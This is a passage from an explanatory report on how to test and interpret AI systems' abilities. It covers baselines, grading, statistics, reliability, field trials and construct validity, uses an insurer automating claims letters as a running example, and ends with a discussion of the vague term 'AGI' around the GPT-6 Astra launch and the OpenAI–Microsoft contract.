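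The study doesn't show that the system beats the doctors who would normally handle such cases. UA.News points out that difficult cases usually go to specialists or whole teams, and the study included neither. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether an AI system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or a hospital team. A generalist seems a more reasonable comparison for the emergency cases, where the system's lead was smaller, at about 34 points.

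Readers can judge a human baseline only if the testers describe it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks testers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them. It also asks what resources the people could use and whether their test differed from the AI's in any way. Testers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgement.

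Developers don't always meet such standards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found noticeable differences. Reports across the industry were weak at providing example questions and detailing how testers had tried to get the best performance from the model.

The number of people matters as well as the number of tasks. If handlers' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of ten handlers is uncertain by more than 6 points either way, however many letters each writes. The company can reduce this problem by using past letters from all its handlers. But those handlers could phone the customer, which the system can't do, and the company should report that difference.

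### Setting the standard and blinding the graders

Senior staff need a rule for which documents to accept. The company might tell them to accept any document they would send without changing the decision, the amount or the reasons. A document could then pass with a clumsy sentence but not with a misquoted policy term.

Nori and colleagues also based their rule on consequences. They scored each diagnosis from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or more as correct, because at that level the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. For instance, "bacterial endocarditis" could count as correct even if the reference answer also named the bacterium.

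The researchers used an AI model, o3, to score the diagnoses, so they compared its scores with doctors' scores on 56 diagnoses by MAI-DxO and 56 by people. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the people's. In four of the five disagreements, the doctors thought o3's scoring was too strict. An insurer that wants to save money by using an automatic grader should run the same check and report results separately for human and AI documents, in case the grader is biased towards either.

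The reference answers may be wrong too. Libnanews reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If those cases were typical, nearly one in five of the original answers was wrong, and a doctor who diagnosed every case correctly would have lost marks on them. The company therefore shouldn't assume that its handlers' past decisions were right. Two senior staff could review each file before the test and agree on the correct decision.

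Graders should not know who wrote each document, because they might be harsher on a machine or more easily impressed by it. The company can put every document in the same template, remove names and mix the handlers' letters with the system's. Two graders should judge each document separately, with a third to settle disagreements. Style can still reveal that a model wrote something, as it sometimes did in GDPval, so the company should also ask graders to guess whether a handler or the system wrote each document. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

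### Limiting time and cost

The company's limits of 30 minutes and $5 prevent a system from writing a thousand drafts of each letter and spending more on choosing the best one than the office pays a handler. The $5 should cover computing and any paid services the system uses.

The system can also create work and delays for other people. If it asks every customer for more documents before deciding, its decisions may be very accurate, but customers will wait weeks for money they are owed. The company should count those requests and report the average next to the success rate.

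Nori and colleagues measured the cost of diagnosis as well as its accuracy. They charged $300 for each visit to a doctor and used a US health system's price list for everything else. The model o3 on its own got 78.6% of cases right but ordered $7,850 worth of tests and visits per patient. One version of MAI-DxO got 79.9% right for about $2,400. Comparing only their accuracy would have missed the much larger difference in cost.

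### Keeping the answers out of reach

A model may have seen the test cases in training. Nori and colleagues reserved the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, and didn't run any version of their system, MAI-DxO, on them until the design was final. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases, so memorised answers probably don't explain its success.

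An insurer's claim files are private, so a model is less likely to have trained on them. The insurer should still choose claims that handlers decided after the model's training data ended, and make sure that the developer can't train on anything it sends. It also needs a separate set of claims for adjusting the instructions and tools, because otherwise its staff might tailor them to the 200 test tasks.

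The easiest leak to miss comes from the company's own records. If the system can search the claims database, it may find the letter that a handler wrote in the same case. The company needs to give the system a copy of each file as it stood on the day the handler started writing.

### How many tasks and repeats to run

The test covers only a sample of the office's work, so the success rate would be somewhat different with another sample. For a simple random sample of *n* tasks and a success rate of *p*, the 95% margin of error is about

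1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 60% success on 200 tasks, this is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.068

or about 7 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. (The uneven sample in the table has nearly the same margin.) Results for a single type of document are much less certain. With only 25 refusals, the success rate of 36% has a margin of about 19 points.

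Suppose a rival system scores 64%. If each system had its own random sample of 200 tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9.5 points, so despite its 4-point lead, the rival could be anywhere from 13 points better to 5 points worse. The company would need roughly 2,300 tasks per system for an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point difference.

Giving both systems the same tasks helps reduce the margin of error, because only tasks that one system passes and the other fails affect the difference in their scores. If the rival alone passes 24 tasks and the first system alone passes 16, the rival still leads by 4 points, but the margin of error falls to about 6. If the rival alone passes 10 tasks and the first system alone passes 2, the margin of error is a little over 3 points and the lead is fairly convincing.

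Testing the company's own claim would also take more than 200 tasks. Even if the system and the handlers were equally good, the test would need about 1,500 documents from each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall of more than 5 points. It would need fewer if both wrote about the same claims.

Repeating each task shows how consistent the system is, but repeats can't replace new tasks. If the system attempts each of the 200 tasks five times, treating the results as 1,000 separate tasks would give a margin of error of only 3 points. In the extreme case where it always gets the same result on a given task, the margin is still 7 points despite the four extra attempts.

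The company should treat all attempts at a task as one cluster when calculating the margin of error. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as those usually reported. The paper also warns that a 2-point gap between models is often within the noise, even on a few thousand questions. Several letters about the same claim should likewise form one cluster, since a system that misreads the policy once may get all of them wrong.

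### Predicting success on untested tasks

If the company starts selling travel insurance, the test results won't cover the new claims. The company could run another test or try to predict the result from what the new tasks require.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It rates each task from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. On the scale for quantitative reasoning, for example, a basic sum would get a low rating and an olympiad proof a high one. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it. METR measures this time directly.

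GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, using written descriptions and three examples for each level. On a sample of tasks, its ratings agreed well with those of five people (average correlation 0.86).

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that don't demand more of anything else. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would have lowered that percentage to below 40% but left the ability score at 4.3, because the score depends on how success changes with difficulty, not on how many hard questions there are.

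Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands gives a rough prediction of whether it will succeed. If a model scores 2 for logical reasoning and a task demands 4, it will probably fail. For better predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical model for each language model that estimates its chance of success on each question from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

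They used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well these estimates separate successes from failures. AUROC is the probability that a random question the language model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than a random question it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the training data, and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions matched the 0.84 on familiar tasks but scored only 0.79 on unfamiliar ones. It took 300 hours to train, compared with four seconds for the method behind the original estimates.

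Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models like GPT-4o. That number probably comes from the method's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but AUROC isn't the percentage of correct predictions. On unfamiliar tasks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.85.

The ratings can also improve a test by showing what its questions require. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable competence in most of the other areas. This weakens the exam's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same kind of ratings to choose a smaller set of questions, which makes testing cheaper.

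An AUROC of around 0.8 would be good enough for the insurer to decide which travel claims to try first, but not to let the system send letters unchecked. The published results also have gaps that matter to a claims office. Zhou and colleagues tested models without tools, and only about 300 of their questions were useful for measuring social understanding, which the system would need when writing to a bereaved customer. The most capable model they tested was OpenAI's o1, and the ADeLe Team has since called for new versions of the method for stronger models and agents. Before relying on a prediction about travel claims, the company should have its graders check it against a random sample of real claims.

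## How to read a functional test's result

Suppose the insurer improves its system and senior staff accept 97% of the documents in a new test. People could use that score to support any of four claims, and each needs more evidence than the one above it:

| Claim | Evidence needed besides the score |
|---|---|
| The system did these tasks | Correct reference answers and sound grading |
| It can do tasks of this kind | New tasks, reworded requests and repeated attempts |
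| It will do them in real use | A trial with real customers, staff and deadlines |
| It has the general ability the test is named after | Agreement with other tests of that ability, and evidence that nothing else explains the scores |

A headline like "AI matches insurance experts" makes the last claim, often with evidence only for the first.

### Whether the grading was right

Faulty answer keys, like those for some of the emergency cases in the MAI-DxO study, can undermine even the claim that a system did the tasks. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions, and all twelve missed the same 107. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then checked the answer keys for those 107 and judged 65 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous.

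Errors in the answer key matter more when scores are close. The four leading models disagreed on 445 questions, and Opus 5.5 found the same kinds of fault in the keyed answers to 60 of them. Doctors would need to confirm the exact numbers, but a lead of a point or two on such a test means little until someone has checked the answer key.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

As with the repeated questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a score from single attempts doesn't show whether errors fall at random or always on the same tasks. Suppose the insurer runs each task eight times. If the errors are random, the system's chance of getting a task right all eight times is

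0.97⁸ ≈ 78%

If it always fails on the same 3% of tasks and never on the others, the chance is 97%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google researchers in November 2026, tests consistency on questions that most people find easy. It groups 544 questions into families of four closely related versions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Each family started from a question that was easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a leading model look absurd if it answered wrongly. At least one of five models from earlier in the year also had to get that question wrong at least once in four tries.

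The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Given four chances, all five succeeded in every family. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions of a question, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They could evidently do what the questions required, so most of the shortfall came from doing it unreliably.

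Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. Someone who wants a model to read contracts therefore has less to worry about than someone who wants it to inspect photographs of damaged cars. The percentages also overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers chose questions that a model had already answered incorrectly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months and invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

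Longer tasks show a similar problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, two sets of tasks five times each. One set involved research on the web and the other customer service for an airline. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

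The consistency score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Average consistency was low for all the models. Over two years, accuracy rose much faster than a combined measure of reliability, which covered consistency, how well models coped with changed conditions, and how well they detected their own failures.

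Psychologists distinguish two kinds of reliability, as *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) explains. Test-retest reliability is how consistently the same test gives the same result, and parallel-forms reliability is how closely different versions of a test agree. To check parallel-forms reliability, Rabanser and colleagues had a model reword each request to the agents they were testing without changing its meaning. Many of the agents did worse on the new wording, although most coped well when the researchers deliberately made the agents' tools fail. This weakness matters for agents meant to deal with customers, who will phrase their requests differently from the testers.

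How much this matters depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably might be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement. They used only one harness for each set of tasks, and their scores are probably out of date because today's leading models are newer than any they tested. The insurer could still apply their method to its own letters in an afternoon.

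### What happens in real use

A system might do well on new, reworded and repeated test tasks but still disappoint at work, because the test left out something that makes the work hard. Researchers can check for this with a field trial, in which they randomly assign real tasks to be done by people with or without AI.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run for METR. The trial included 16 experienced software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for accepting changes. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor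 Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A two-hour task took about 23 minutes longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The gap between the last two rows of the table is perhaps the more lasting finding. Even after doing the work, the developers believed that AI had saved them time. An employer who asks staff whether a system helps may get an equally mistaken answer.

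Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown. Many of these factors were specific to the setting, and the researchers warn against concluding that AI tools are useless elsewhere or that later models wouldn't help in the same projects.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

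But the method had stopped working well. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, which are the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than it measured, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much larger.

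Studies of company records avoid the problem of volunteers, but they can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a Harvard study of over 700 companies. After introducing coding agents, the companies produced 30% more code, but the rate at which staff completed planned tasks and features didn't change significantly. Reviewing and merging a change took 49% longer. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes an MIT and Wharton study of over 100,000 developers, in which agents that work alongside the developer led to a 65% increase in proposed changes but only a 20% increase in releases. Both studies suggest that writing code faster moves the delay to the people who check it.

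More recent estimates are higher and less direct. In a survey reported in May, METR (2026) found that technical workers typically thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation relies on standard economic assumptions and assumes that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. The two studies of company records give reason to doubt that the extra code is worth as much as the old.

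These studies measure how much AI helps people, but an insurer that wants to replace its claims handlers needs evidence about a system working alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some evidence of this kind from OpenAI's own research, estimating that agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The insurer could get better evidence by sending a random half of its simpler claims to the system for three months. It could then compare the two halves on complaints, wrong payments and total staff time, including time spent checking and correcting the system's work.

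### Why an exam predicts less about a model

Someone who passes a law exam can usually do many things the exam doesn't cover, such as remember what a client said yesterday or notice that a contract is missing a page. The examiners don't need to test these abilities because people who can pass the exam nearly always have them.

Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review) that this reasoning fails for AI systems. She uses "jagged" to describe strong results on some problems alongside surprising failures on similar ones. Exams for people rest on unstated assumptions, including that candidates haven't memorised large parts of the internet. A person who knows the law had to learn it from limited reading, which takes abilities a lawyer also needs. A model may have reached the same answers in another way, in which case its score is weak evidence of those abilities.

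Mitchell gives the example of a school arithmetic problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. Their size doesn't matter, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. In a 2025 study by Apple researchers, every model tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this. A child who could solve the problems without these details might also stumble, but we wouldn't expect a mathematician to.

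Krakauer's common factor describes how models compare with one another, so it need not contradict Mitchell. We can't tell from it whether a model that matches a lawyer on an exam also matches a lawyer at remembering clients.

Even among models, whether the stronger one can do nearly everything the weaker one can depends on the kind of work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on software tasks in unfamiliar code. The scores of the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42 across tasks. They differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. By contrast, *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on translating advanced mathematics into a form that software can check. In pairwise comparisons, the stronger model typically failed only two of the tasks that the weaker one had solved. A total score is therefore a good guide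 to which of those mathematical tasks a model can do, but a much weaker guide to which of the software tasks it can do.

A common reply is that people are uneven too. A skilled surgeon may be bad at spreadsheets. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. The comparison is unfair if we excuse a tired accountant's slip but treat a model's slip as proof that it can't do arithmetic.

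The reply shows that jaggedness doesn't prove a system lacks intelligence, but it is less helpful to someone deciding what to trust a model with. We know from a lifetime's experience in what ways people's abilities are uneven, so an employer knows without testing that the surgeon can count coffee mugs, whereas somebody has to check whether a model can.

### Does the test measure what its name promises?

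A test can lack construct validity, meaning that it fails to measure the ability it is meant to measure, for several reasons. GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems in Krakauer's analysis, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Models answer word problems, and their score is the percentage of final answers that exactly match the key. That score could misrepresent their reasoning ability if the problems cover too little of it, if models can solve them some other way, or if the scoring rejects correct answers in an unexpected format.

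*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Different tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a test of "social understanding" ranks models in the same order as a chemistry exam, it might be measuring little more than the models' size and quality of training. The second check is difficult to apply to language models because their scores on many tests rise together.

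Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well benchmarks meet such standards. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, narrowed them down by keywords and automatic screening, and had 29 experts choose and assess 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. Almost all of these had a weakness somewhere:

| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of benchmarks |
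|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

A definition is of limited use if others reject it, and 47.8% of the definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Results can also mislead when tasks are chosen because they are easy to obtain. The AIME, a mathematics contest that many developers use to test models, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues note that a good score there wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

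When two of the review's experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also includes no papers after 2024, so it doesn't cover GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, whose tasks are much closer to real work. It is still good evidence that a benchmark's name alone isn't enough to show what the benchmark measures.

Some test designers state the limits of what a high score shows. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions with definite answers. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) explains that a high score would show expert-level performance on such questions, but wouldn't by itself suggest that a model could do research autonomously or was AGI.

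### Scores that are too high or too low

Leaked questions can make a score too high. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Scale AI keeps some questions private to check whether developers have fitted their models to the public ones. Tuning a harness to a test has a similar effect, as the Duke University harness for ARC-AGI-3 showed.

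A system can also answer new questions correctly for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a network that learned to recognise skin cancer from photographs. It was more likely to classify a mark as malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had more often placed one beside malignant marks. Removing the rulers would have exposed the problem, but testing the network on new photographs from the same clinics wouldn't have.

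Scores can also understate what a model can do. A harness that did not retain information lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and poor instructions can also lower scores. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two ways to test whether a model can distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". Testers can ask the model which sentence is better, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Models often do better on the second test, because the first also requires them to make and report a judgement about grammar.

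Comparisons between people and models can also mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. In one study, people beat language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

### Performance and competence

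These cases illustrate the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. A nervous student can fail an exam despite knowing the subject, and one who cheats can pass without knowing it.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence in machines, as psychologists do in infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float without support. This suggests that they do know, and drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

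A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because signing didn't require him to speak, his failure was much better evidence that he lacked the ability.

Millière and Rathkopf think AI researchers apply the distinction mostly in one direction, readily suspecting that a good score hides a lack of competence but seldom that a bad score hides competence. Besides unsuitable instructions, they say a model can fail misleadingly because it has too little computation before it must answer, or because different methods inside the network interfere with each other. They add that a model's method needn't be human, as long as it works on new cases.

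It isn't always obvious what counts as an unfair obstacle. Language models did well at puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but Martha Lewis and Mitchell found that they did worse when the puzzle used a rearranged alphabet. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models of the time did badly without a tool for running code. On that account the test had measured counting, but people also have to keep track of positions, and one might reasonably think this is part of solving the puzzle.

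Almost anyone could defend a failing model by claiming that some obstacle hid its competence. A serious version of this claim should name the obstacle and predict that the model will succeed once testers remove it. Giving the models a counting tool would test such a prediction, as Lampinen's addition of examples did. If the model still fails after several such tests, the simplest explanation is that it can't do the task.

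A system's hidden competence is useful to the insurer only if the company can bring it out at work. If the system misreads policies because its instructions are confusing, the company can rewrite the instructions and test again. If the system succeeds only when an expert has prepared every file by hand, the company should count the expert's time as part of the cost.

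## Whether to keep, narrow or drop the word

An insurer that reads its test results carefully can decide what to automate without using the word "AGI". But executives, journalists and lawyers do use it, and two episodes in 2026 showed the problems this can cause. In both, the word's vagueness caused most of the trouble, and the idea of a brain in software caused very little.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

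OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the press briefing that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about then, adding, "I think it might be about this model." He said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (NDTV, 2026), but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition of AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

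Brockman was more guarded when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler quotes this exchange from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Sam Altman had called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

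OpenAI was more cautious in its written announcement than its president was. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the most intelligent in the world but doesn't call it AGI. The term appears there in the name of the ARC-AGI tests. Some journalists still attributed the AGI claim to the company, including Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*.

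News outlets also gave readers different definitions of AGI. Franzen used the economic definition in OpenAI's charter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* described AI that can "learn and reason like humans". Hindustan Times defined AGI as a system that can transfer its reasoning and knowledge across many domains. A reader could accept Brockman's claim under one of these definitions and reject it under another.

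OpenAI chose the charter's definition itself, and the launch results don't show that Astra meets it. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits the definition into breadth and autonomy, and finds that Astra moved further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. But Astra scored only 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and even lower on AutomationBench, so it left much of the work in both tests undone. Neither score compares Astra with people.

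It is also hard to see why AGI should have arrived with this model in particular. OpenAI's launch page includes scores on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Astra scored 61.2, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If that index is a fair measure of general ability, Anthropic's model was ahead. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived", Brockman shared the post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one".

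Gary Marcus objected that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Marcus offered his own ten-point definition and judged that Astra met only one or two of its points. The ARC Prize Foundation also declined to call Astra AGI, despite its near-perfect score on the foundation's games.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, were more worried about the numbers. OpenAI revised several of them after the launch, including Astra's hallucination rate, which it changed from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Reuel and Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests with small changes to get the highest possible score. Live Science also mentions that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft to 99.9% on the live page. The foundation recorded both scores, at different levels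 of reasoning effort, which probably explains that change.

### The clause in Microsoft's contract

A contract needs more precise terms than journalism does, because the parties must be able to tell whether a condition has been met. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how OpenAI and Microsoft tried to set a test for whether AGI had been achieved. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. The public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's charter, which doesn't specify which work counts or who decides.

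In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed the year before that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a different thing. A narrow program that was extraordinarily good at trading shares might qualify, while a system as capable as any person might not if competitors gave away something similar for free.

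The companies also had to settle who would judge. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration. The agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced that October added the panel of experts to check any declaration. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced another set of terms:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
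|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Last until AGI | End, so OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Runs through 2032, even after AGI | Runs through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Last until the panel verifies AGI | Run through 2030, up to a total cap |

The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. It describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Two months earlier, the companies had jointly said that their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Brockman's answer at the Astra briefing supports Willison's reading. The companies had replaced the word with dates and a limit on payments, which are much harder to dispute.

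### A picture of a brain or no clear picture?

Neither episode depended on anyone believing that OpenAI had built a brain, though some people may still take "AGI" to mean that. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that three people can use "AGI" and wrongly think they are discussing the same thing. One means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with access to tools. Another means AI that could run civilisation without people. The third means "an AI that works exactly like the human brain, consciousness and all". Toner's example is an illustration rather than survey data, but it shows how a brain-like AI can be one of several meanings of a vague word.

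Hanna and Bender (2025) make a more direct connection in *The Myth of AGI*. They think that "AGI" is meant to inspire awe, and compare this with a 1956 report in which Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, called human beings "very complicated machines". In their account, Minsky thought that replicating key parts of the brain would lead to AI. This is evidence of an old association between AI and brains, but Minsky was writing four decades before the first known use of "artificial general intelligence", so the association can't be peculiar to that term.

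The vagueness of "AGI" seems to be a bigger problem than the picture of a brain it can suggest, partly because the vagueness makes that picture possible. If a speaker explains that the term means a system that outperforms people at most paid work, the listener has no reason to imagine a brain and knows which evidence would count. If the speaker says only that AGI need not resemble a brain, the listener still can't tell whether the speaker means o3 or a machine that could run civilisation.

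### The case for dropping it

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AGI is a poor goal for the field. They describe six "traps" that make it hard for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

- *Illusion of consensus.* People who use the same word assume that they want the same thing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to disagreement itself. People also disagree about what privacy and fairness are, and open argument helps those ideas adapt to new circumstances.
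- *Supercharging bad science.* Almost any result can look like progress towards a vague goal. Researchers may present a useful tool as if it confirmed a scientific hypothesis, or decide after an experiment what it was supposed to test.
- *Presuming value-neutrality.* Deciding which abilities count as intelligence involves judging which are worth having. A mathematical definition such as Legg and Hutter's can make that judgement look purely technical.
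- *Goal lottery.* Luck and money can make a goal popular when it has little scientific or social merit. The examples include OpenAI's economic definition of AGI and the race for top benchmark scores.
- *Generality debt.* Researchers who promise a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight notions of generality in machine learning, from handling a variety of tasks to doing things that surprise people.
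- *Normalized exclusion.* A small group sets goals that affect everyone. Many of the people affected have no say, AI researchers often overlook experts in other fields, and few organisations outside large companies can afford the computing power.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers name specific goals, pursue many of them and involve more people in choosing them. They consider the objection that a better definition of AGI would be enough, and concede that Morris and colleagues' levels avoid some of the traps and that other definitions might too. But they argue that people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want one vision to unite the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also think "intelligence" and "general" now carry so much hype that careful definitions can't remove it.

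The argument is strongest on the illusion of consensus, which the coverage of Astra illustrates well. It is weaker on benchmark races and computing costs. Companies would still compete for the top score in programming even if nobody had heard of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that the word makes such problems worse, but they don't compare research that uses it with research that doesn't. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI.

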